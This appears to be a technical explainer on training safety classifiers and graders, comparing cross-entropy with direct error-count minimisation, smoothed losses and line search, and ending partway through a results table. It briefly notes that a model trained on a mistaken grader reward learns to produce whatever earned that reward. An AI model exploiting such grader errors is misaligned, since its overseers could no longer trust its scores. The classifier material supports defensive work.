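# Training safety classifiers and graders to minimise errors counted against human labels

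## Safety classifiers, graders and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that marks a prompt or an AI system's output as harmful or acceptable. A grader is a model, usually a language model following written instructions, that gives another model's output a score or verdict. Companies that run AI systems depend on both because no staff could read everything these systems take in and produce. To test a classifier or grader, developers collect examples with verdicts from people, known as human labels, and count how often the model's verdicts differ from these labels. This is the error count. Developers differ on whether to train the model to minimise this count or to pursue another goal in training and use the count only as a check.

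Classifiers mostly work as filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls them a primary layer of defence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator that uses several in sequence. One set checks the request before any image is generated, and a further model checks the material going into the generator and then the finished image. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar filter for its Claude models, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage.

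Graders are used mostly in evaluation, in place of people. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert human grading is the gold standard but is slow and expensive. In several of its tests, a prompted language model matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Graders also supply the reward in training. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service, which the company is now withdrawing, in which a grader scores each answer and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. When a grader used this way makes a mistake, the model learns to produce more of whatever earned the mistaken reward, whereas a mistake in a filter affects only one item.

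OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists several sources of labels for the company's public moderation model: de-identified real-world data, expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning, in which the current model helps to pick the examples most worth labelling. Such a classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the written policy that the labellers applied. Checking a grader takes fewer labels. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators labelled 30 responses each, giving 90 responses two human labels each. The grader agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9%. Some of the errors counted against a grader are therefore cases on which two people would also have disagreed.

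Some reference labels come from a model rather than from people, so counting errors against them measures agreement with another model. In the tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements by a grader as the right answer.

### The error table

Every verdict on a labelled example falls into one of four cells.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: acceptable |
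|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | hit | false alarm |
| Classifier passes it | miss | correct pass |

The usual metrics are ratios of these cells:

- Accuracy is hits plus correct passes, divided by all examples.
- Precision is hits divided by everything flagged.
- Recall is hits divided by everything harmful. The miss rate is the remainder.
- The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by everything acceptable.
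- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, explains that a high false-alarm rate blocks safe content and makes a product worse to use, while a high miss rate exposes users to unsafe content. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show which kind a model is making. For example, the grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which marked a language model's answers to legal questions, agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. Nearly all its errors came from being too strict, often with answers that were right but underspecified.

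A model that flags everything has perfect recall, so Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, reported recall together with false-alarm rate and F1 when they compared 19 safety classifiers. In the published table for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image filter caught 598 of the 685 violating images made in standard mode, and the prompt filter caught 529. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1%. The table has no column for acceptable images that the filters blocked, so their precision is unknown.

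Precision depends on how common harm is in the test data. The classifier LR-GUARD, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reached 95.0% precision and 95.5% recall on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Its false-alarm rate was 4.0%. These rates correspond to 9 misses and 10 false alarms. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on 10,000 prompts of which 100 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 96 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 396 safe ones, and its precision would drop to about 19%.

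Most classifiers give each item a score and count it as harmful if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but causes more false alarms. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compared several simple classifiers at a threshold of 0.25. The one with the highest precision (96.3%) also had the lowest recall (86.0%), while the best overall had 95.2% precision and 95.9% recall. Part of that gap may only reflect where 0.25 falls on each model's scale. It is fairer to compare recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, with each model's threshold set so that it flags, say, 1% of acceptable items.

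### The error count and its cost-weighted form

Write $y_i$ for the human label on example $i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for acceptable) and $\hat{y}_i$ for the classifier's verdict. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The error count over $n$ examples is the sum of these losses:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i] = \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}$$

Other metrics use the same ingredient. In *BanglaShield* (2026), which tests classifiers on Bangla prompts, the miss rate is an average of such ones and zeros over the unsafe prompts alone. If the two errors differ in importance, each gets a cost:

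$$C = c_{\text{miss}} \times \text{misses} + c_{\text{fa}} \times \text{false alarms}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and has a 1% false-alarm rate misses 10 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, for a total of 109 errors. A classifier that flags nothing misses all 100 harmful outputs but makes no other errors, for a total of 100.

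| | Misses | False alarms | Error count | Cost if a miss counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 10 | 99 | 109 | 199 |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

When every error counts equally, the filter that does nothing is more accurate than the other filter, at 99.0% against 98.9%. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the do-nothing filter's weighted error is five times the other's. The ranking flips once a miss counts more than 1.1 times as much as a false alarm. The weighting therefore determines what a model learns when training minimises the weighted error, and someone has to choose it because the labels don't specify how bad a miss is.

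Developers can decide how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm without noticing. OpenAI warns that datasets dominated by one label can lead a model to guess that label, and advises balancing the set or giving rare cases more weight. If a developer keeps the 100 harmful outputs from the example and a random 100 of the acceptable ones, the working classifier makes about 11 errors and the silent one makes 100. But discarding the other 9,800 acceptable outputs has the same effect, on average, as counting a miss 99 times as much as a false alarm, and few people would choose that number if asked.

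The right weights for misses and false alarms also depend on where a classifier sits. In Anthropic's two-stage filter, a false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange on for a closer look, so many of them are acceptable there. Anthropic's earlier, single-stage filter raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points; with the new design, the rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic. The 19 classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested tended to err towards misses rather than false alarms. Counting both errors equally would push models towards misses wherever harm is rare in the training data, though the tendency could have other causes.

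### Why gradient descent cannot use the count

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight (a number that training adjusts), the method computes how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a harmful output scores 0.31 and the threshold is 0.5. The classifier misses it, which adds 1 to the error count. If a small change in the weights improves the score to 0.312, the output is still a miss and still adds 1, so the measured slope is zero. The count changes only when a score crosses the threshold, and there it jumps by 1, so the slope is undefined. Grosse writes in *Training a Classifier*, a set of course notes, that "Gradient descent will go nowhere." Cho (2025) observes in *Machine Learning* that this leaves trying many settings of the weights and keeping the best, which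 is notoriously difficult. Ways around the problem include replacing the count with a smooth approximation and using reinforcement learning.

The standard approach is to minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count, and to apply a threshold afterwards. For classifiers the usual surrogate is cross-entropy. The model converts its raw score into a probability $p$ that the item is harmful, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is $-\log p$ for a harmful item and $-\log(1-p)$ for an acceptable one. In Grosse's comparison of two wrong predictions on a positive example, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 0.00001 gives a loss of 11.5, although each counts as one error. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is $p - y$, where $y$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for an acceptable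 one. For the harmful output at 0.31 the slope is −0.69, so training raises the score strongly, and this effect weakens as the probability nears 1.

A smooth loss is not enough on its own. Grosse also considers the squared difference between probability and label, which is smooth too, and finds that its slope almost vanishes for the examples the model gets most confidently wrong. This slows learning, but it can also help, since the labeller got some of those examples wrong.

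*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates a theorem about convex surrogates, which are stand-ins for the error rate with a bowl-shaped curve. Minimising such a surrogate also minimises the error rate if and only if the curve has a negative slope at zero. Cross-entropy meets this condition. But the theorem assumes the true distribution of data and a model free to take any shape, and real training has neither. With a finite model, the classifier with lower cross-entropy can make more errors. Suppose there are ten harmful outputs and the threshold is 0.5. A classifier that gives all ten a probability of 0.51 makes no errors, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. Another gives nine of them 0.99 and the last one 0.40. It makes one error, yet its average cross-entropy is 0.10. Much of the dispute over training directly on the error count is about how often this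 happens in practice and whether it matters.

A model trained on cross-entropy still needs a threshold, which is easier to choose if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI's moderation model returns scores alongside its yes-or-no flags, so developers can set their own threshold. Kang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that scores from classifiers built on language models are calibrated, and they used only the verdicts.

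### Testing on separate data, and bounding the error rate

Developers normally split their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set, use the tuning set for other choices, such as the threshold or the wording of a grader's instructions, and reserve the held-out set for the final test. The final test needs separate examples because the option that scores best on the tuning set may owe part of its score to luck. For example, if twenty drafts of a grader's instructions all have a true error rate of 10%, with independent errors, the best of them will typically show about 6% on 200 tuning examples, and reporting that figure would understate the true error rate.

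Even a clean held-out set gives only an estimate of the error rate. For *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations, people audited a random 300 interactions that a Claude Opus 5.5 grader had judged. The grader's safety verdicts matched theirs on 269, leaving 31 errors, or 10.3%. Another random 300 would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% upper confidence bound allows for this variation. It is calculated from the sample by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples. For 31 errors in 300, the bound is just under 14%, and a cautious developer would plan around that figure. The bound accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for mistaken labels or for data unlike the sample.

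### Three positions

Some developers would train directly on the error count, either with a trainable version of the 0-1 loss, like the one in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026), or by rewarding a reasoning model for matching expert verdicts, as OpenAI did with its internal Safety Reasoner. Others would train the model to estimate the probability of harm, and weigh misses against false alarms only afterwards, when setting the threshold. Still others would leave the weights unchanged and revise the grader's written instructions until its verdicts agree with the labels. Dev and colleagues tried several forms of this last approach against expert grades.

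## The case for training on the error count itself

A filter either blocks an output or lets it through. With the threshold at 0.5, it blocks a harmful output that scores 0.55 just as it blocks one that scores 0.95. Supporters of training on the error count conclude that making a correct verdict more confident is wasted effort. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who classify items with AI help, similarly treats the error rate as the right objective when a worker has to give a yes-or-no label. It considers cross-entropy, which it calls log loss, suitable for a worker who reports a probability.

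### How cross-entropy can prefer the worse classifier

In the earlier example of ten harmful outputs, the classifier with the lower cross-entropy made one more error than the other, but the difference can be larger. Suppose two classifiers judge the same ten labelled items, again with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Probability given to the true label | Errors | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.55 on nine items, 0.45 on one | 1 | 0.62 |
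| Classifier B | 0.95 on seven items, 0.45 on three | 3 | 0.28 |

A developer who picks the lower cross-entropy picks B, which makes three times as many errors as A. Training on cross-entropy can likewise favour changes that fix no errors. Starting from A, raising the nine correct items from 0.55 to 0.95 would cut the total cross-entropy by 4.9 without changing any verdicts. Moving the one wrong item from 0.45 to 0.55 would remove the only error but cut the total by just 0.2.

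Some of B's errors may come from the threshold. If all three are harmful outputs that scored 0.45, and the acceptable outputs scored 0.05, lowering the threshold to 0.4 removes all three errors. But if one of the three is an acceptable output that scored 0.55, no threshold classifies all ten items correctly.

This argument assumes that the model has limited capacity, so it can't both become confident on the nine items and correct the tenth. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) shows that a model needs only one bit per item to minimise the 0-1 loss, namely whether the probability of harm is above one half, but needs the probability itself to minimise cross-entropy. Take two equally common kinds of prompt, one harmful 60% of the time and the other 95% of the time. The best verdict on both is "harmful", so a model that can't tell them apart makes no extra errors, but its cross-entropy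 is about 0.10 higher per prompt than that of a model that can. Training on cross-entropy will use capacity to learn that distinction, perhaps at the expense of a prompt near the boundary. The result concerns the information an ideal predictor needs, so it doesn't show how often real networks make this trade-off.

*Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves that choosing a model by cross-entropy can greatly increase the error in a related problem, where the aim is to predict an average and the score is the mean absolute error. When none of the available models is exactly right, the one with the lowest cross-entropy can have an error on the order of the square root of the best available error. If the best model is off by 0.01, the chosen one might be off by something like 0.1, even when there are only two models to choose from. This is a worst case, though, and it concerns predicted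 averages rather than verdicts. The theorem about convex surrogates rules out such a conflict between cross-entropy and error only for a model that can represent any function.

### One bad label can outweigh many borderline errors

The error count also limits the influence of badly wrong labels, because every disagreement adds one to it, however confident the classifier is. Suppose an annotator accidentally marks bomb-making instructions as acceptable, and the classifier gives them a 0.9999 probability of being harmful. The cross-entropy on that item, measured against the mistaken label, is 9.2, while a borderline error with a probability of 0.45 on the true label has a cross-entropy of 0.8. Under cross-entropy, the mistaken label therefore weighs more than eleven borderline errors, and training may shift the decision boundary to accommodate it.

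For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an item by a weight and adds up the results, the reason is easy to see. Let $m$ be the item's margin: the classifier's raw score, with a positive sign if the verdict is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. The cross-entropy is then

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

For a badly wrong item, this loss is close to $-m$, so it keeps growing as the item moves further to the wrong side, whereas the 0-1 loss stays at 1.

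Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, illustrated the effect with 300 points in two classes, a tenth of them outliers. They fitted a straight boundary with three surrogate losses, including the cross-entropy of logistic regression and the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which also penalises wrong items in proportion to their distance from the boundary. Each of these boundaries made at least 61 errors, while the best possible line made 39. The example was built to show the problem, and its outliers lie far from the other points. Training on the error count protects against such outliers but not against a mistake that annotators make consistently, because a model that learns the mistake has fewer errors counted against it.

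### The cost of finding the fewest errors

Even for a linear classifier, finding the weights that make the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty arises when no linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, since standard methods quickly find such a boundary if it exists.

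A flat boundary can still split a finite dataset in only finitely many ways, so an exact search is possible. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives a method that provably finds the minimum. With two features, each item is a point on a plane and the classifier is a line. Some line through two of the points leads directly to a best split, so it is enough to try the line through every pair and count the errors on either side. With $D$ features, the method tries the flat surface through every set of $D$ points. Nguyen and Sanner had already used this idea, but without proving that it always works. He and Little also halve the work by counting errors only once per surface. If a surface makes $l$ errors on a dataset of $N$ items, swapping the verdicts on its two sides gives $N - D - l$ errors.

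For 150 points with three features, there are 551,300 surfaces to try, which takes at most 1.2 seconds. An earlier exact method, from 2013, sorts points into right and wrong one at a time and abandons branches that can't lead to the best solution. He and Little estimate that it could take about 10 billion seconds, or 317 years.

The running time grows roughly as $N^{D+1}$, where $N$ is the number of items and $D$ is the number of features. With three features, doubling the data multiplies the time by 16. The real datasets that He and Little solved exactly had between 72 and 975 items and between two and six features. A language model represents a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer of a safety classifier is usually a linear model, but for 100,000 labelled prompts with 768 features each, the formula gives about $10^{3845}$ steps, so exact minimisation is infeasible even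 for that layer.

For larger problems, He and Little give up the guarantee. They split the data into blocks, solve each block exactly, keep the points that produced the best solutions, and repeat until the remaining data is small enough to solve exactly. Others replace the count with a steep but smooth curve, or search by changing a few weights at a time. *Quadratic Convergence of Smoothing Newton's Method for 0/1 Loss Optimization* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents a fast method for minimising the count itself, but its guarantee holds only if the search starts near a solution.

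### Errors on the training data

Most direct comparisons of the two approaches are old and use small models. Nguyen and Sanner compared logistic regression and a support vector machine with several count-minimising methods on seven datasets, most of them medical, from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Of those methods, minimising a smoothed version of the count did best overall.

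| Dataset | Items | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Smoothed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Liver | 345 | 99 | 99 | 89 |
| Cmc | 1,473 | 468 | 464 | 418 |
| Heart | 270 | 39 | 39 | 27 |
| Indian | 583 | 154 | 154 | 146 |
| Pima | 768 | 166 | 166 | 156 |
| Sonar | 208 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are errors on the training data. Over the seven sets, the smoothed count made 849 errors and logistic regression 945, a reduction of about 10%. On Sonar, which has 60 features for only 208 items, the surrogates already made no errors. When Nguyen and Sanner added 10% noise, the totals rose to 1,135 and 1,279.

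Exact minimisation avoids some of the errors that the surrogates make. On their six small datasets, He and Little found that it gave training accuracies 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points above the best of three standard linear methods. When they fitted curved (quadratic) boundaries to four artificial datasets of 100 points each, the exact method made 9, 16, 17 and 16 errors, while a support vector machine made 17, 26, 21 and 22.

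So classifiers trained on surrogate losses do make more training errors than the minimum possible, sometimes considerably more. But a method that searches for the fewest training errors ought to do better on that measure, and a developer cares about errors on outputs that the classifier hasn't seen.

### Errors on held-out data

Most of the advantage disappeared on held-out data. Without added noise, Nguyen and Sanner's smoothed count was only on par with the surrogates. With 10% noise, it had the lower error rate on five of the seven datasets. On Pima, for example, its error rate was 25.7%, against 28.6% for the support vector machine, but on Heart it did worse, at 20.1% against 19.4%. All five gains were smaller than the spread the paper reports around each figure. The noise was also rather favourable to the count, since it consisted of random points spread over twice the normal range of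 each feature, all given the same label.

Hasan and Pal (2015), in *A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss*, reran the 2013 method on four of these datasets using its published code, alongside their own smooth loss.

| Errors over four datasets | Training | Held-out | Held-out, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 329 | 348 | 422 |
| Support vector machine | 326 | 348 | 425 |
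| Smoothed count of 2013 | 300 | 368 | 463 |
| Hasan and Pal's loss, original search settings | 294 | 354 | 374 |
| Hasan and Pal's loss, search settings tuned per dataset | not reported | 340 | 359 |

The 2013 method had fewer training errors than logistic regression but more held-out errors, with or without noise. This pattern is typical of overfitting, although Hasan and Pal attribute much of it to search settings that need tuning for every dataset. Their own loss beat the surrogates on clean held-out data only after such tuning, by 8 errors in 348.

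It did better on larger text datasets, which are closer to moderation work. On a collection of 350,000 web pages, some of them spam, the tuned version had an error rate of 6.56%, compared with 7.26% for logistic regression. On 2,000 reviews each of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, its error rate was 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points lower than logistic regression's in every category. Hasan and Pal added no noise to any of these datasets. Their loss is a cross-entropy whose probabilities can never reach zero, which caps the penalty for any one item, so it is not quite the error count. The gains may come from the cap, in which case a developer could get them without giving up probabilities.

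The results of He and Little are the most favourable to the count. In tests on held-out data, their method beat all three standard linear methods on 11 of 14 datasets, including four of the six that it could solve exactly. The margins on those four were between 0.4 and 1.3 points. Some of the larger datasets, where the method was approximate, showed much bigger gains: on one with 1,146 items, it reached 79.7% against 70.6% for the best alternative. He and Little see this as a refutation of the belief that exact minimisation must overfit, and cite a standard bound in support. With high probability, for a linear classifier,

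$$E_{\text{test}} \leq E_{\text{train}} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right), \qquad n = \frac{N}{D+1}$$

where the two $E$ terms are error rates and $n$ is the number of training items per adjustable weight. With 1,000 items and three features, $n$ is 250, and a low training error means something. With 768 features it is 1.3, and the bound is of no practical use. The reassurance is therefore strongest for models far smaller than a modern safety classifier.

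Bonyadi and Reutens (2018), in *Optimal-margin evolutionary classifier*, also found that the lead shrank on test data. Their method minimised an error count weighted so that both classes mattered equally. They scored each model by how well it ranked positive items above negative ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On Parkinson, a dataset of medical voice recordings, their method led a tuned support vector machine by 9.5 points in training and 2.0 on test data. On Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, it led by 2.0 points in training and trailed by 2.0 on test data.

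Only one of these comparisons involved a neural network. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, trained models to tell apart two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Their linear model trained to minimise the error count reached 83% test accuracy, against 82% for a support vector machine. With a hidden layer of 20 units, a network trained to minimise the error count reached 86%, while one of the same size trained on cross-entropy reached 89%. Training took 2.6 hours for the first network and about 30 seconds for the second. Xue and colleagues chose their method's settings by its accuracy on the test images, which should have favoured it.

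Xue and colleagues also point out that when the classes are easy to separate, many boundaries make no training errors, so the error count gives no basis for choosing among them. In their simulation, the search stopped at the first such boundary, which lay right beside one of the classes, while the support vector machine put its boundary in the middle. Designers of count-minimising methods have often added a second goal for this reason. *Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Zhai, Xia and colleagues, 2013) describes a boosting method that combines many weak classifiers to reduce training errors. When it can't reduce them any further, it adds more classifiers to widen the margins. This second step rewards confidence again, which is wasteful according to the argument for training on the error count.

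### No direct test on language-model classifiers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared training a language-model safety classifier on the error count with training the same classifier on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy remains the default. *GLiGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a classifier trained on cross-entropy to judge the safety of prompts and responses and to name the type of harm. Its developers saw overconfident predictions in early experiments and added a term to the loss to discourage them. This is consistent with the complaint that cross-entropy keeps pushing classifiers towards greater confidence, but it doesn't show that this led to any wrong verdicts.

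The small-model results are a weak guide here. A large network can often fit nearly all its training labels, as the linear models did on Sonar, and the capacity argument is much weaker when it does. The argument would matter more for a small filter that has to screen every exchange.

The closest recent work is on learning human preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) replaces the usual logistic loss, the counterpart of cross-entropy for pairs of answers, with a smoothed 0-1 loss that becomes steeper during training. It argues that the usual defence of surrogate losses assumes the model can represent the truth, which a single preference model can't do when people want different things. Safety labels may have a milder form of this problem, since annotators applying the same policy still disagree on some items.

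## Approximations that make an error count trainable

Because the error count is flat almost everywhere, gradient descent can't lower it directly. Engineers in speech recognition and machine translation also judged their systems by counting mistakes, and they faced this problem long before language models had safety classifiers. Some replaced each step in the count with a smooth curve. Others kept the count and searched for the best value of one weight at a time. Researchers at Google later adapted the smooth approach to targets such as the highest recall at a given precision, which are often closer to what a filter's operator wants.

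### Replacing the step with a smooth curve

Juang and Katagiri (1992), in *Discriminative learning for minimum error classification*, proposed training a classifier to minimise its probability of misclassification, and reported better results than with several traditional designs. Katagiri, Juang and Biem (1992), in *Discriminative Feature Extraction*, break the method, known as minimum classification error training, into three steps:

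1. The recogniser scores how well each class (each possible word, say) fits the recording.
2. A formula compares the score of the right class with a smooth average of its rivals' scores. The result is positive if the recogniser is wrong and negative if it is right.
3. An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, turns this number into a loss between 0 and 1.

A safety classifier has only two classes, so the number in the second step is just the margin $m$ with its sign reversed. The loss on one item is

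$$\ell = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Km}}$$

where $K$ sets how steep the curve is. A confidently right verdict adds almost nothing to the total, a confidently wrong one adds almost 1, and an item exactly on the boundary adds 0.5. As $K$ grows, the curve approaches the step and the total approaches the error count. Unlike the step, the curve has a usable slope:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -K\,\ell\,(1-\ell)$$

The slope is steepest at the boundary, where its size is $K/4$, and shrinks on both sides. The table gives its size for three wrong verdicts: one borderline, one clearly wrong and one badly wrong.

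| Loss | $m = -0.1$ | $m = -1$ | $m = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Sigmoid, $K = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid, $K = 10$ | 1.97 | 0.0005 | about $10^{-12}$ |
| Sigmoid, $K = 100$ | 0.0045 | below $10^{-40}$ | below $10^{-40}$ |

With $K$ at 1, every error still influences training, but the total matches the error count poorly. For example, a correct verdict with a margin of 0.5 adds 0.38 of an error. With $K$ at 100, the total matches the count closely, but only items right next to the boundary influence training. This protects the count from mislabelled outliers, but it also prevents training from correcting genuine errors that start far on the wrong side of the boundary, and there may be many of those early in training.

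A developer can also stop partway between cross-entropy and the count. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification*, define a family of losses with a single setting $\alpha$. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, the loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\left(1 - p^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this loss becomes cross-entropy. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes $1 - p$, the chance of an error if the model samples its verdict from its own probabilities. Policy-gradient training uses sampling to lower the same quantity for a grader that writes out its verdict. The mislabelled bomb-making instructions outweighed eleven borderline errors under cross-entropy, but they weigh as much as 3.0 of them at $\alpha = 2$ and 1.8 in the limit. Sypherd and colleagues found that logistic regression classified handwritten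 digits more accurately with $\alpha = 2$ than with cross-entropy. They also note that the slope of the loss shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, which makes the best classifier harder to find.

### Why the slope goes up in stages

A flatter curve has fewer local minima, which are points where every small change makes the total worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Nguyen and Sanner's 2013 method therefore starts with $K = 2$, finds the best weights it can, and uses them as the starting point for $K = 20$ and then $K = 200$. Gradient descent still gets stuck, so after each descent the method also shifts the weights one by one, by up to a set distance in either direction, and resumes from any point where the total is lower.

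Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models*, apply the same idea to translation and grammatical parsing. They point out that doubling every weight in a linear model has the same effect as doubling $K$, so the optimiser can cancel out an increase in $K$ by shrinking the weights. To prevent this, they control how uncertain the model's probabilities are and reduce that uncertainty in stages.

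The smoothed error count is still hard to minimise. Smith and Eisner cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast general method can get within any constant factor of the lowest error count, even with only two possible verdicts. Each wrong verdict adds at least 0.5 to the smoothed total, so the lowest smoothed total is at least half the lowest error count. It is also never more than the lowest count. A fast method that reliably found the lowest smoothed total would therefore get within a factor of two of the lowest count, which the proof rules out. Katagiri and colleagues promise only a local minimum. They mention simulated annealing, a random search that finds the true minimum if it runs forever, but reject it as far too slow.

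They also suggest that smoothing may help on new data. The error rate changes in steps as the weights move, and these steps get smaller with more training examples, so the surface approaches a smooth curve. Smoothing the error rate on a small dataset might therefore have an effect similar to adding examples. The expected error of a linear classifier over a whole population is often smooth already, so *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) derives formulas for it and minimises those instead of a smoothed sample count.

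Minimum classification error training still overfitted in practice. Shimodaira, Rokui and Nakai credit it with better recognition than methods that estimate probabilities, but their paper, *Improving the Generalization Performance of the MCE/GPD Learning*, is about preventing it from overfitting. The original formula already included another remedy, an offset that moves the curve sideways. With $K$ at 10 and an offset of 0.2, a correct verdict with a margin of 0.1 still counts as 0.73 of an error, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from that item. Yu, Deng and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Minimum Classification Error Training*, show that the offset acts as a soft margin, the same kind of safety distance that a support vector machine maintains.

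*Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* smooths the error count with an operation on a whole set of scores, rather than a separate curve for each item. The operation maps the scores to numbers between 0 and 1 with a fixed sum, keeps their order, and has a usable slope throughout.

### Searching along a line

Machine translation systems of the early 2000s chose among candidate translations using a weighted sum of a few component scores. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a search for these weights that uses the actual error count, without smoothing. The search varies one weight and holds the others fixed. The error count can change only at values of that weight where some output changes, and simple algebra gives those values exactly.

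Suppose a safety classifier gives each item a score $s$, and its developer wants to add a second signal $h$ with weight $g$. The combined classifier flags an item when $s + g \cdot h$ is above 0. The developer has four labelled items.

| Item | $s$ | $h$ | Human label | Flagged when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | harmful | $g > 1$ |
| B | −2 | 1 | acceptable | $g > 2$ |
| C | −3 | 1 | harmful | $g > 3$ |
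| D | 4 | −1 | harmful | $g < 4$ |

The verdicts flip only at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the developer needs to count errors just once per interval.

| Value of $g$ | Misses | False alarms | Error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, C | none | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | C | none | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | none | B | 1 |
| Above 4 | D | B | 2 |

Two separate intervals tie for the fewest errors, but the interval from 3 to 4 leaves a false alarm and the other leaves a miss. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the interval from 3 to 4 is better, with a weighted total of 1 against 10. The error count is the same everywhere within an interval. One common recommendation, which *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) repeats, is to take the midpoint, here 3.5, to keep the setting away from values at which a verdict would flip.

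Smoothing can mislead on the same four items. With $K$ at 1, the smoothed total has a single minimum, at $g = 2.5$, where the real count is 2. With $K$ at 10, there are two minima, near 1.5 and 3.5, and both are correct. But a developer who starts with a gentle curve and then steepens it begins at 2.5, halfway between them, and tiny differences decide which one the search reaches, whereas the line search finds both.

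In translation, each sentence has many candidate outputs instead of two verdicts. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, explain the procedure geometrically. As one weight varies, each candidate's score traces a straight line, and the system outputs the candidate whose line is highest. The output changes only where a different line becomes the highest. The algorithm finds these crossings for every sentence, merges them into one ordered list, and moves along it, updating the error count at each one. It then sets the weight to a value in the interval with the fewest errors and repeats the search for another weight, or along a direction that changes several weights together.

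Candidates whose lines are never highest don't affect the result, so nobody has to evaluate them. This can save so much work that, according to *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring*, other researchers found it feasible to have people judge the remaining candidates during training. A developer could then minimise errors against new human judgements.

### What line search achieved, and its limits

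Och's search improved on maximum likelihood, the counterpart of cross-entropy for these translation systems. Smith and Eisner later compared both with their own staged smoothing method. They set eight weights using 200 sentence pairs per language and tested on 2,000 others. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | Finnish to English | French to English | German to English |
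|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.02 | 5.31 | 7.43 |
| Och's line search | 10.27 | 26.16 | 20.94 |
| Smoothed error, sharpened in stages | 16.43 | 27.31 | 21.30 |

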